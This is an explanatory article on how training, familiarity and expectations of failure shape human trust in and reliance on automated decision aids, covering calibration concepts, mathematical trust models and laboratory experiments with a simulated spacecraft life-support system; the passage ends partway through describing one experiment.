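# How training, familiarity and expectations of failure shape trust in new automated decision systems

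## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Psychologists and engineers who research trust in automation study how people come to depend on machines that advise them or act for them, and why they often depend on them too much or too little. These machines include autopilots, alarms, cruise control, medical software and programs that rewrite computer code. The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other, and experimenters took up the idea over the next two decades, often using simulated industrial plants. Users of a new system have no record of its performance, so they have to judge it by what they have been told, any training that came with it, their memories of similar machines, and the first few results.

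Suppose an operator at a chemical plant receives a new decision aid, an automated system that gives a diagnosis, recommendation or warning that a person may follow or reject. When pressure drops, the aid uses sensor readings to identify either the pump or a valve as the cause. On its first day, it identifies the pump. The operator shuts the pump down, loses an hour of production, and then finds a stuck valve. The wrong diagnosis is a first failure, meaning the first error a user meets in a system that has worked for them so far or that they have just begun to use.

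The operator's trust, meaning her willingness to depend on the aid when its failure could harm her or her task, will probably drop, but her reliance may not. Reliance is what a person does, such as following the advice or leaving a system in control, whatever they say they feel. On a night shift with three other alarms sounding, she may follow the aid because she has no time for anything else. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which people who reported low trust still relied on a poor system under heavy workload, and others in which people who reported high trust chose manual control. Acceptance, the willingness to use a system at all, can also stay the same while trust falls. The operator may want to keep the aid as a second opinion but believe little of what it shows.

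Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions of use. If a software update makes the aid less reliable, trust that was about right can become too high without any change in the operator. A drop in trust after the first failure may improve calibration or worsen it. An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten diagnoses (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if its errors are independent), so operators should expect early mistakes even from a good aid. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust, whatever the technology. A vendor's persuasive demonstration could achieve that, and raise acceptance among operators, without teaching them when the aid fails.

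### How far to follow an imperfect aid

The standard account of calibration comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which compares a person's trust with the machine's capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse. Trust below it is distrust, which other writers call undertrust, and can lead to disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

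Suppose the plant operator alone names the right cause in 75 cases out of 100, and the aid does so in 90. Suppose also that there are only two possible causes, and that the operator and the aid make their mistakes independently. Both are then right in 67.5 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in 2.5. They disagree in the other 30, and the aid is right in 22.5 of those.

| What the operator does when she and the aid disagree | Correct diagnoses per 100 |
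|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 75 |
| Sides with the aid half the time, at random | 82.5 |
| Always sides with the aid | 90 |
| Overrules two thirds of its mistakes, and a tenth of its correct answers | 92.75 |
| Overrules all of its mistakes and nothing else | 97.5 |

An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad should follow the aid every time, since it is right in three disagreements out of four. Undertrust can lose her up to 15 correct diagnoses per hundred. To get more than 90 right, she has to spot the cases where the aid fails, and overruling it helps only when she is more likely than not to have caught a mistake. Overtrust means she misses the mistakes she could have caught, at most 7.5 per hundred on these figures. The loss is much larger if the aid's accuracy falls to 60% in some condition, say during start-up when the sensor readings are unsteady. An operator who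 keeps following the aid in that condition does worse than she would alone.

The independence assumption is optimistic. If the aid fails on the same obscure faults as the operator, she can catch fewer of its errors, and in the extreme case none.

Lee and See add two properties of trust that a single reliability figure doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a 60% aid nearly as much as a 95% aid has poor resolution, even if her trust is right for one of them. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose that 80 of every 100 faults at the plant are common and 20 are rare, and that the aid is right on 95% of the common ones and 70% of the rare ones, for an average of 90%. An operator whose trust matches that average trusts the aid slightly too little on common faults and far too much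 on rare ones, where she is more accurate on her own, at 75%. Telling her the average during training would not fix this.

### Where training, familiarity and expectations come in

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review *Trust in automation*, which has the same main title as Lee and See's earlier paper, sorts the influences on trust into three layers. It covers 127 eligible studies, from 101 papers dated January 2002 to June 2013, of people working with an automated system towards a goal. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, and varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust concerns the particular system and has two parts.

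Initial learned trust, which a user has before using the system, matters most for a new aid. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024) summarises the model and lists the sources of this trust as experience with similar systems, brand reputation and an understanding of the technology. Dynamic learned trust develops during use, as the user relies on the system to some degree, sees how the work turns out and adjusts their trust, which then affects how much they rely on it the next time.

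Expectations therefore belong mostly to initial learned trust, with some contribution from disposition. One dispositional belief that bears directly on first failures is the perfect automation schema, the tendency to see automation as infallible. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work that split this schema into high expectations of automation and all-or-none beliefs, in which a machine either works perfectly or is broken. In that work, people with all-or-none beliefs lost significantly more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not.

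Familiarity with older systems contributes to initial learned trust, and familiarity with the system in use contributes to dynamic learned trust. Training is harder to classify than the model suggests. Familiarization means exposure to a system's normal and abnormal behaviour before real use, through description, practice or both. A briefing or a manual involves no interaction with the system, but familiarization can also include simulator sessions in which the trainee sees the aid fail. For learning, these sessions count as interaction, even though no real equipment is at risk.

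Successful training gives the user a mental model, an understanding of what a system does, how it does it and where it stops working. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it operates, and purpose is why its designers built it. The operator on her first day has almost no performance to judge, but a trainer can explain process and purpose. Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these should be sturdier than trust based on one, though the evidence they cite is largely about trust between people. If they are right, an operator who knows why the aid confuses valves with pumps may take the first failure more calmly.

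People may not retain what they learn about a system only from a description. Walker and colleagues recount a road study in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limits that the drivers never encountered on the road disappeared from their mental models of the system. Walker and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure experience by the number of different situations a person has seen, not only by hours or kilometres.

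Older evidence suggests that familiarity raises trust. Lee and See report that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, and that factory operators who had used computer systems before were more trusting and accepting of new ones. These findings don't show that the pilots or operators were better at judging when not to rely on automation, and pilots differ from students in many other ways.

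The layers have held up fairly well as a vocabulary. In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) had a humanoid household robot approach each participant twice, and found that general propensity to trust, initial trust and trust during the encounter were distinct but connected. Walker and colleagues, however, find the border between situational and learned trust unclear, since users learn from every situation. They propose a simpler split between expectations, which form before use, and calibration, which happens during use.

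### Complacency, automation bias and the errors they produce

If the aid recovers from its bad start and works well for a month, the operator may become complacent, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. This definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough, and researchers have not settled on one. Merritt and colleagues describe how researchers often infer complacency only when somebody has missed a failure, which is close to circular. They also describe an alternative that compares actual checking with an optimal rate. That rate is not obvious, since looking away may be sensible when the aid is reliable and other work is waiting. In one experiment they cite, the automation's reliability affected complacency when operators had several tasks but not when they had only one.

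Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which is following a system's advice when the advice is wrong, or to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system gave no warning. The needless pump shutdown on the first day was a commission error. If a valve sticks next month and the operator overlooks it because the aid gave no warning, that will be an omission error. Some researchers reserve "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for taking no action when there is none. Drnec and colleagues explain that this distinction is useful because frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while frequent misses reduce reliance.

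General attitudes toward automation are a poor guide to who will stop checking it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others, the opposite of what one would expect. This may be partly because of the questionnaire, which Merritt and colleagues point out asks mainly about trust in things like cash machines and automatic landing systems. They wrote new items about monitoring under heavy workload and tested them on 475 people online. The new items correlated with complacency (with a magnitude of 0.42), but only with complacency in imagined scenarios, where people said how often they would check.

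### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty ways of measuring it, of three kinds. In self-report measures, people describe their own trust. Behavioural measures record what people do with the system, and physiological measures record signals such as heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity.

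The best-known questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, which some later researchers dispute, and critics have found that it biases answers towards the positive. Kohn and colleagues report that scales made up for a single study are even more common, often with just one question about how much the person trusts the system. A single question is quick enough to repeat dozens of times, so researchers can use it to track changes in trust. But results from different home-made scales are hard to compare. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) add in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that many questionnaires mix two definitions of trust. Lee and See define it as an attitude towards the system. Many automation researchers also borrow a 1995 model from the organizational researchers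 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the other party does.

Behaviour is easier to record without interrupting anyone. Experimenters count how often people agree with the advice, verify it before acting, and take back control. Some attach a penalty to verification, such as a 30-second delay, because real checking takes time too. Counting every agreement would overstate reliance. In the plant, the operator and the aid would give the same answer in 70 cases out of 100 even if the operator never saw the advice. Some researchers therefore record the person's own answer first and count only the cases where the advice contradicted it.

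Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, because people follow advice for other reasons. They may be busy, bored, or afraid of the consequences of being wrong alone. Stites and colleagues note that two people can both rely on a system when only one of them thinks highly of it. Reported trust and checking can also diverge. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlations between the two across people and found that the average was quite low, so someone who trusts a machine more than a colleague does will not necessarily depend on it more. Mathematical models of trust have the same problem, since they have to be fitted to either reported trust or behaviour.

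Benk and Sokol (2026) criticize the idea of calibration in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way. The typical experiment varies how trustworthy a tool is and records how much people rely on it, and studies have used how often people follow its predictions as evidence for both.

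Suppose the operator believes, correctly, that her aid is right 90% of the time. Her trust is calibrated, and if she cannot tell its good advice from its bad, her best policy is to follow it every time. If she instead sides with it in only two thirds of their disagreements, picked at random, she will agree with it in 90 cases out of 100. That rate appears to match the aid's reliability, but she will get only 85 diagnoses right, five fewer than if she had always followed it. A training study that reports only agreement rates can therefore show that behaviour changed, but not whether trainees came to a more accurate view of the system. Unless it also reports the accuracy of their final decisions, it cannot show whether the change improved those decisions.

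Benk and Sokol also object that calibration assumes a known right answer and a fixed problem. That seems fair for a decision such as choosing between two careers, where advice may change what the person wants and no one learns how the other choice would have gone. The objection is weaker in the control room, where someone can check the answer by opening the valve.

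## Models of how expectations and experience combine

The plant operator began with an expectation of the new aid, and on her first day it made one wrong diagnosis. A model of trust has to specify how much that error changes what she expects of the next diagnosis. Researchers have proposed several rules, some as equations and some in words, which differ on whether a bad start does lasting damage to trust.

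### Counting successes and failures

The simplest rule treats trust as an estimate of how often the aid is right. Because the operator is unsure of the true figure, the model represents her belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over every possible reliability from 0 to 1. The curve's shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b, which work like counts of past successes and failures. Her best estimate is the mean, a/(a + b). Each correct diagnosis adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes a decision aid, designed by van Maanen and colleagues in 2007, that used this rule to estimate how often it and its user were right. Applied to people, the rule is a benchmark that describes someone who assumes the aid's reliability is fixed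 and gives every result equal weight.

Suppose the operator starts with a = 1.8 and b = 0.2. Her estimate is 0.90, but she holds it weakly, because a + b = 2 gives her expectation only as much weight as two observed diagnoses. If the first diagnosis is wrong, b rises to 1.2 and her estimate falls to 1.8/3, or 0.60. A colleague with the same initial expectation sees 20 correct diagnoses first. His estimate rises to 21.8/22, or 0.99, and one wrong diagnosis then lowers it only to 21.8/23, or 0.95.

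If the operator keeps using the aid and it gets the next 20 diagnoses right, she also reaches a = 21.8 and b = 1.2, which gives an expectation of 0.95. A failure on first use lowers her expectation far more at the time than a later failure would, but the lasting effect is the same because the model uses only the total numbers of successes and failures. If two people have seen the same results in a different order and still differ long afterwards, the model is wrong about at least one of them.

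A single failure changes a strongly held expectation less than a weakly held one. A failure lowers an estimate of m by m/(a + b + 1), so the drop shrinks as a + b grows. All three operators in the table below start with an estimate of 0.90.

| Strength of the expectation (a + b) | Estimate after one failure on first use | Estimate after 20 diagnoses, only 12 of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
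| 20 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The last column shows the effect of a firm expectation that turns out to be wrong. The aid there is right 60% of the time, less often than the operator on her own (75%), but with a strength of 200 she would keep following it. Training could strengthen her expectation with evidence of how the aid performs. If she works through 20 simulated faults and the aid gets 18 right, her estimate stays at 0.90 and the first real failure lowers it only to 0.86. A vendor's persuasive demonstration could limit the drop just as well if she believes it. She would react calmly in both cases, so an observer could not tell from her reaction whether her trust is calibrated.

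### Giving failures more weight

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, kept the Beta distribution but gave each person their own weights. A success adds one weight to a, and a failure adds another, usually larger, weight to b. In one of their illustrations, the failure weight is 2.5 times the success weight. With weights of 1 and 2.5, a wrong first diagnosis lowers the operator's trust from 0.90 to 0.40. Her colleague, whose failure comes after 20 successes, falls to 0.89. After 20 successes following her early failure, the operator's trust is also 0.89, so order still has no lasting effect.

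Weighting successes and failures unequally changes the level at which trust settles. For an aid of reliability r, with success weight s and failure weight f, that level is rs/(rs + (1 − r)f), which equals r when the weights are equal. If failures weigh 2.5 times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.78 for a 90% reliable aid and 0.48 for a 70% reliable one, however long the person uses them. The operator would still prefer the 90% aid's answers to her own, since 0.78 exceeds her own accuracy of 0.75. If the ratio rose above three, her trust in that aid would settle below 0.75, and she would prefer her own answers even though the aid is more accurate.

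Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission, in which drones flagged possible threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. They estimated each person's weights from ten initial trust ratings and one further rating every ten trials, using the other participants' data as a guide. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's older model. For most people, the fitted weight for failures was larger than the weight for successes. The test was fairly easy because they corrected the model with each new rating, and they did not compare it with simply repeating a person's last rating. The model also fitted some people badly. The ratings of one group, whom they called oscillators, swung up and down throughout, and four participants reported almost no trust at any point.

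Trust can fall faster than it rises even if people weight successes and failures equally, so evidence of this gap supports unequal weights less than it seems to. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an imperfect aid, and to rate their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised trust by 1 to 2 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by about 4 to 5. The plain Beta model also produces such a gap. At an estimate of 0.75, a failure moves the mean three times as far as a success because the failure is more surprising.

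The level at which trust settles is a better test. Yang and colleagues found average final ratings of 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If a rating of 74 means an estimate of 0.74, these figures imply that failures weighed roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes. Reading the ratings this way is a large assumption, since nobody told the participants to use the scale like that.

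In the same experiment, trust fell by 5.0 points when people abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice, but by 3.7 points when they kept their correct answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid had made the same mistake both times. By that logic, the operator who loses an hour of production to a wrong diagnosis should lose more trust than one who catches the error before touching the pump. Neither version of the model can represent this difference, because a count of successes and failures treats both cases alike.

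### Trust that carries over from one trial to the next

The older model comes from an experiment that John Lee, who later co-wrote Lee and See, published with Neville Moray in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, whose two pumps and heater they could control automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Trust rose slightly until the first pump fault, on trial 26, and then fell sharply.

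Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which trust depends on its own previous value, on faults and on the plant's output. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the coefficients, which come to:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × output now − 0.013 × previous output

Output is a percentage of the best possible performance, and the fault term ranges from 0 for no fault to 4 for the largest. If output holds steady, the largest fault lowers trust by 2.96 points on the trial where it occurs. The drop shrinks to 0.50 points one trial later and 0.29 the trial after that, and is almost gone ten trials after the fault. A fall in output would deepen the drop, but that effect fades in the same way.

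In this model, a recent failure affects trust much more than an old one. After 21 trials with one fault, trust has fully recovered if the fault came at the start, but is at its lowest if the fault came at the end. Lee and Moray based their choice to look back only one trial on the data, and Raeth and Reising report that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) also concludes that a model with a single carry-over term is a reasonable approximation.

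To predict how fighter pilots would react to failures in combat, Raeth and Reising replaced the previous values in the model with weighted averages over many past moments. They assumed that experienced pilots weight old results more evenly than novices do. In their simulation of a mission with seven failures, the experienced pilot lost less trust at each failure than the novice but took about 17 minutes longer to regain 90% of full trust. This difference follows from their assumption, which they based on their reading of the literature. They had no pilots' ratings to check it against.

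The Beta model can also give recent results more weight. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes models that multiply old trust by a forgetting factor, which one application set to 0.85. If the operator and her colleague both multiply a and b by that factor before adding each new result, her trust is 0.99 after an early failure followed by 20 successes, and her colleague's is 0.85 after 20 successes followed by a failure. Discounting old results is sensible if the aid may have changed since last month, but it wastes useful evidence if the aid has not changed.

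Some evidence suggests that recent experience has more influence on trust than earlier experience. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a grid for odd circles alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they had found. When agents of different capability alternated from trial to trial, a model that included earlier trials predicted trust better than one that treated each trial separately. Dekarske and colleagues suspect a recency bias, though moving between three agents is different from getting to know a single aid.

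Lee and Moray's equation also has weaknesses. It can produce trust values below 1 or above 10, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it gives no reason for adding its terms together and that its measures of fault and output are specific to one simulated plant. It also covers trust but not use. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports two further experiments with the same kind of plant, which showed that use depends on both trust and the operators' confidence in their own manual control. In one of these experiments, trust and self-confidence, along with a term for each person's habitual bias, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. An operator who trusts her own diagnosis even less than the automation may therefore rely on the automation as much after a failure as before.

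### When a failure ends the learning

All the calculations so far assume that the user sees every result. Gao and Lee (2006) dropped that assumption in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. In their model, trust moves part of the way towards the user's current belief about what the automation can do. That belief moves towards the truth while the user can watch the automation perform, and drifts back to the user's initial expectation when they cannot.

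How much initial expectations matter depends on whether people can judge the system without using it. Gao and Lee point out that air traffic controllers can watch the radar even while disregarding its information, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. After a failure, a person who expected the sorter to be good will drift back towards that view and may try it again, while a person who expected it to be bad will stay away and never learn otherwise.

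Lee and See describe the same loop, in which a small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand. The first then sees it succeed and trusts it more, while the second gets no such evidence. An early failure could have the same effect, and the loss of trust could last for months, even if both operators learned by the Beta rule, because they would no longer see the same results. An experiment on the order of failures therefore has to show every participant every result, whether or not they follow the aid.

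### Perfect machines and disappointed users

The perfect automation schema is a theory about people's initial beliefs. Its all-or-none component, in which a machine either works perfectly or is broken, is easy to express in the same terms. Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the aid never errs and a 20% chance that it is correct only half the time. Her estimate is again 0.90. One failure rules out the flawless aid, so her estimate drops to 0.50 and stays there however many successes follow. Her colleague, who has seen 20 correct diagnoses and is almost certain that the aid is flawless, also drops to an estimate of 0.50 after one failure.

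The theory therefore predicts that earlier experience will not protect trust from a first failure, and that later successes will not restore any of the trust lost. Real people presumably hold milder versions of the belief and recover some trust. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, suggest the schema as a reason people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Underestimation is poor evidence for the schema, however, because users who merely give failures extra weight will also underestimate reliability.

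A more specific prediction is that people will forgive a human partner for errors they would not forgive in a machine. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared trust in human and machine partners in a simulated process plant. Some participants could hand a pump over to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another person but was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined, which fits poorly with the idea that people expect perfection only from machines. However, trust was more strongly linked to the decision to hand over the pump when participants believed their partner was a machine.

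In the second psychological account, which concerns disappointment, people judge a result by how far it falls above or below what they expected. Consumer researchers call this expectation disconfirmation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Akash and colleagues that includes such a gap. After each trial, trust moves by a fraction of the difference between the latest experience and current trust. Other terms move trust towards a running average of past trust and towards a fixed expectation that the user started with.

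It follows that a person who expects more loses more trust after the same failure. But this is also true of the plain Beta model. With a strength of 2, one failure lowers an operator who expects 0.90 by 0.30, to 0.60, and an operator who expects 0.60 by 0.20, to 0.40. The operator who expected more still ends up with more trust. The gap in Akash and colleagues' model cannot reverse this order either, because it moves trust only part of the way towards the latest experience.

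Disappointment adds something new only if people who expected more of an aid trust it less after it fails than people who expected less. Researchers can test for this reversal by telling groups different reliability figures for the same aid. They also need to check how strongly each group holds its expectation, because a firm belief in a high figure would hide any disappointment.

### Success, carelessness and checking

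The third account covers what people do as well as what they believe. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, propose two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust, so the user puts less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong as a result, which is likely with a reliable aid, the saved effort is a reward and the user checks even less. Other researchers call a similar process learned carelessness. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and restores checking. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

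The negative loop requires the user to notice a failure. If an operator checks only three diagnoses in ten and never hears about mistakes in the rest, an aid that is right 90% of the time will look 97% reliable to her. Lee and See argue that trust may continue to grow despite occasional faults because people monitor trusted automation less. Lee's dissertation supports the link between trust and monitoring, since operators more often monitored the controllers they distrusted. A user whose checking has lapsed therefore counts some failures as successes, and no choice of weights will correct that error.

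Manzey and colleagues tested the loops with 88 engineering students who managed faults in a simulated life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. As they had expected, trust rose with correct diagnoses, fell steeply after a failure and needed about 20 further successes to recover. But students who had seen the aid fail at the start kept checking its diagnoses almost completely, even as their trust returned. A model fitted to trust ratings would have wrongly predicted that they were becoming careless again.

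The evidence for the positive loop was weaker. If carelessness builds up with success, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have been more likely to accept a wrong one than students who had seen five, but there was no significant difference. Two hours in a laboratory may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

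### Telling the models apart

The models differ most clearly in what they predict for two people who have each seen 20 successes and one failure. Each row below starts from the same expectation as before, 0.90, except the row for Lee and Moray's equation, which uses its own scale.

| Model | Failure first, then 20 successes | 20 successes, then failure |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, equal weights | 0.95 | 0.95 |
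| Beta, failures weighted 2.5 times | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Beta with a forgetting factor of 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, largest fault | fully recovered | about 3 points down |
| All-or-none belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of these five models predicts that the person with the early failure will end up trusting the system less than the person with the late one. If experiments found that result among people who had seen every outcome, they would refute all five models and suggest that first impressions have a special effect, for instance that an early failure makes people interpret later results less charitably. A fair test should continue for another 20 successes after the late failure, so that a temporary drop in trust has time to fade. At that point, the counting models predict equal trust for both people, and in the models that give more weight to recent results, both failures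 have almost no remaining effect.

Manzey and colleagues' trust ratings are evidence against two rows of the table. In the group whose first failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell to slightly below its starting level. Equal weights predict 0.95, which is above the starting level, while a failure weight of 2.5 predicts 0.89, just below it. The slow recovery in the group with the early failure is hard to reconcile with a strict all-or-none belief, at least for the average student. But the experiment cannot show whether order matters. The students who saw the aid fail at the start saw it fail again at the end, so they had always seen one more failure than the comparison group, and any counting model would predict that they would trust it less.

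## Laboratory experiments on seeing an aid fail

A trainer who introduces the plant operator to her new aid can tell her that it sometimes makes mistakes, or can let her watch it make one. A demonstration requires a simulator, staged faults and several hours, while a warning takes a minute, so the demonstration is worth doing only if people learn more from it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have compared the two in several experiments, all with the same simulated spacecraft. Researchers elsewhere have studied whether an error in the first minutes of use reduces trust and reliance more than the same error later on.

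### The simulated life-support system

The Berlin simulation, AutoCAMS, automatically keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space cabin within limits until something breaks. A valve may block, leak or stick open, or a sensor may give wrong readings. A master alarm then lights up, and the participant has to identify the fault, choose the matching repair from a menu and keep the cabin stable by hand for the 60 seconds that the repair takes. After a wrong choice, the alarm stays on and the participant has to continue controlling the cabin by hand. Participants also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking leaves less time for these tasks.

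When an alarm appears, an automated aid names the fault. Participants can accept its diagnosis at once, or first compare it with tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. The screen hides each reading until a participant clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds, so the researchers can log every reading the participant opened before deciding. Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings were needed to check each diagnosis, between two and four for most faults, and scored participants by the share of those readings they opened. They could calculate this score even when the aid was right, so they did not have to infer complacency from a missed failure.

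The participants were engineering students who were new to the task. They spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before being introduced to the aid. The researchers then warned them all that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The training studies therefore compare people who had only heard this warning with those who had also seen the aid fail. Because everyone received the warning, the experiments cannot show how much it helped.

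### A first failure after a warning

In the first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, 18 of the 42 students who used an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis despite the warning. The aid had correctly diagnosed 18 faults over about two hours before this error. Students used one of three versions of the aid, which carried out different amounts of the repair, but the version made no significant difference. Another 14 students worked without an aid, and 13 of them identified the same fault correctly, so most of the students whom the aid misled could probably have solved the problem alone.

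The students were still better off with the aid. When it was right, they chose the correct repair almost every time, while students without it did so about 91% of the time. On these figures, an aid that is right with probability p helps if p + 0.57(1 − p) exceeds 0.91, assuming 43% of users follow each of its mistakes. It therefore has to be right at least about 80% of the time, and this aid was right 18 times out of 19. Training against commission errors can add to the benefit, and it matters most where one wrong repair does far more harm than a correct one prevents.

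Most of the students kept checking. On average they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline over the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were relevant but not needed to settle the diagnosis. Counting every click would therefore have made the students look increasingly complacent, when they were mostly becoming more efficient. Checking was less thorough on the hardest faults, where a full check meant adjusting the system and watching how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair for them were the most likely to skip that step.

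### Lessons that cover one kind of failure

Before these experiments, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants see the aid give false diagnoses during training, and only warned the others about them. The participants who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Only about a fifth of all participants (around five people) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to compare error rates between the groups.

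These trainees did not look at the system any more often than the others while no alarm was showing. The false diagnoses had apparently made them suspicious of the aid's diagnoses, but they still trusted it when it raised no alarm.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses faults. They trained 24 new students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring instructions. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten training faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight. For the rest, it detected and correctly diagnosed all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

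| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Warned, and saw two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

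Training with missed alarms sharply reduced omission errors but had no effect on commission errors. Each group had about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first missed alarm (80% versus 18%) is too large to attribute to chance.

When the alarm missed a second fault, the untrained students did almost as well as the trained ones. Overlooking one real fault seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training. An easier second fault is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped the trained students too, and their figure stayed the same. So the training mainly moved students' first experience of a failure from the test, where it led to errors, to a practice session. This prevented at most one error per person in the simulation, but in a real plant one such error could cause an explosion.

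It is not certain that seeing the failures caused the improvement. To make sure trainees noticed the missed alarms, the researchers asked them to write down every fault they noticed and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Trainees in that group therefore also practised finding faults without an alarm, with feedback, which may account for part of the improvement.

Bahner and colleagues welcome the narrowness of the effect because it means that people can trust one function of a device without trusting another. Lee and See would call this high specificity. One would also expect it of a careful learner. The aid failed to report two faults during training, but the eight diagnoses it did give were all correct, so the trainees had no new reason to doubt its diagnoses. The result is inconvenient for trainers, however, because they have to stage a failure of every function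 that matters, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. Bahner and colleagues also note a conflict with Muir and Moray, who found in 1996 that distrust of one part of a simulated plant spread to other parts.

*Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016) examined both kinds of failure in a single experiment. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with automation that either worked perfectly, overlooked faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with overlooked faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, as in Berlin. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missing alarms did. The three kinds of training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test, as one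 would expect if everyone was now learning from the same events.

### One early failure, and the next

Manzey and colleagues ran the largest of the Berlin experiments, with 88 students, to find out how good and bad experiences combine. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported it in *Misuse of automation*, where they describe how the students were prepared. Students practised for about four hours on the first day and took a 45-minute test on the second, and only those who passed went on. On the third day they were introduced to the aid, in the version that carries out the whole repair once the user confirms its diagnosis. It worked correctly in a short practice trial.

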